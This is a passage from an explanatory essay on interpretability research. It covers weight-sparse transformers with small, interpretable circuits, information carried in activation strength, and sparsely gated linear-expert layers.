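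The main example of weight-sparse training is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

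A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a concept widely. The method also eases the shortage of neurons, because researchers can widen the model without adding nonzero weights. Jermyn and colleagues had hoped to add neurons this way without much extra compute, but they fixed the connections at random and the loss rose substantially. Gao and colleagues instead used training to determine which connections to keep.

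They measured how small a part of the model could perform a task. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many neurons and other components as it could while keeping the loss at a target level, fixing each removed component at its average activation. When weight-sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary text, the circuits that remained in the weight-sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections.

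The researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. In the circuit for nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would mislead the model and that a very long list would dilute the signal, which they could not have predicted from a two-minute look at a neuron's top examples.

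SoLU's slowdown is less than 1%, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models, and had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a possible way around this, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense one, the dense model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark.

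Even these models are not fully monosemantic. In the more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several components that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models were too narrow.

### Information in the strength of an activation

The weight-sparse models don't have SoLU's loophole because they apply no normalization between the activation function and the map back to the residual stream. The circuit test also guards against hidden features better than the SoLU count did, because the removed components are frozen. Any information they carried about the input can't reach the prediction, so a circuit that depended on it would fail the test.

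But how strongly a component activates can also carry information. In the circuit for nested lists, one coordinate of the residual stream represents the depth of nesting by its strength. To see how common this is, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in each circuit with two values, low and high. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but not all. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller, so it may also push more information into the activation strengths.

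The four-feature example shows how much information a neuron's activation strength can carry. If the neuron takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four features, and token i has an output weight of 10i and a constant bias of −5i², each value favours a different token. In a new calculation, the loss falls to about 0.01, compared with 0.69 for the best on/off neuron. Recording only whether the neuron fires would reveal nothing about which feature is present, because it fires on every input. Graded signals aren't necessarily hard to understand, since nesting depth is a clear concept, but a description of such a neuron has to explain what its different strengths mean as well as when it fires.

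### Many neurons with a few active

Another design keeps activations very sparse but greatly increases the number of neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons and a gating network that selects a few of them for each token. The selected neurons are linear:

output = Σ gᵢ · (w_in,i · z) · w_out,i

Here z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the weight from the gating network, and the sum covers only the selected neurons. The selection is the layer's only nonlinear step. The gating network chooses among n neurons by combining two lists of only √n scores each. By the study's sizing rules, a layer in its model with about 4 billion parameters has 160,000 neurons and uses 128 per token, while the dense model of the same depth and width has 2,304 per layer.

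Unlike weight sparsity, this design did not reduce performance. Schug trained models with equal amounts of arithmetic at each of four compute budgets and found that those with the new layer predicted text at least competitively with dense models and other mixture-of-experts designs. Adding a nonlinear activation function to the neurons worsened predictions, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Training times may still differ when the amount of arithmetic is equal, because current hardware runs dense computation more efficiently.

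There is much less evidence on interpretability. Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and compared the gating weights at different tokens. Names tended to have similar gating weights, as did pronouns, punctuation marks and forms of "to be". The tokens with gating weights most similar to those for "dog" included other animals. Schug also took sentences such as "The turtle was slow" and swapped in the gating weights from a sentence about a different noun, which moved the prediction only moderately toward that noun's adjective.

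These tests examine groups of neurons and do not show whether any single neuron has one meaning. Schug cites encouraging work by Herbst and colleagues, in which neurons in mixture-of-experts models became less polysemantic as fewer experts were active. The cross-entropy argument still applies, but with a pool of 160,000 neurons, fewer features share each one.

A neuron's contribution also depends on w_in,i · z, which can be large or small, positive or negative. Comparing gating weights ignores this factor, so two tokens with identical gating weights can produce different outputs. Moreover, because w_in,i · z is linear in z, if the gating network always selected the same group of neurons with the same relative weights, one could mix their input directions and undo the mixing in their output directions without changing what the layer computes. A feature would then not be tied to any one neuron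 in the group. The neurons are distinguished only by differences in when and how strongly the gating network selects them, and Schug found that neurons sharing an entry in one of the two lists tend to be selected together. A distributed feature could pass through such a group at full strength without a normalization to enlarge it.
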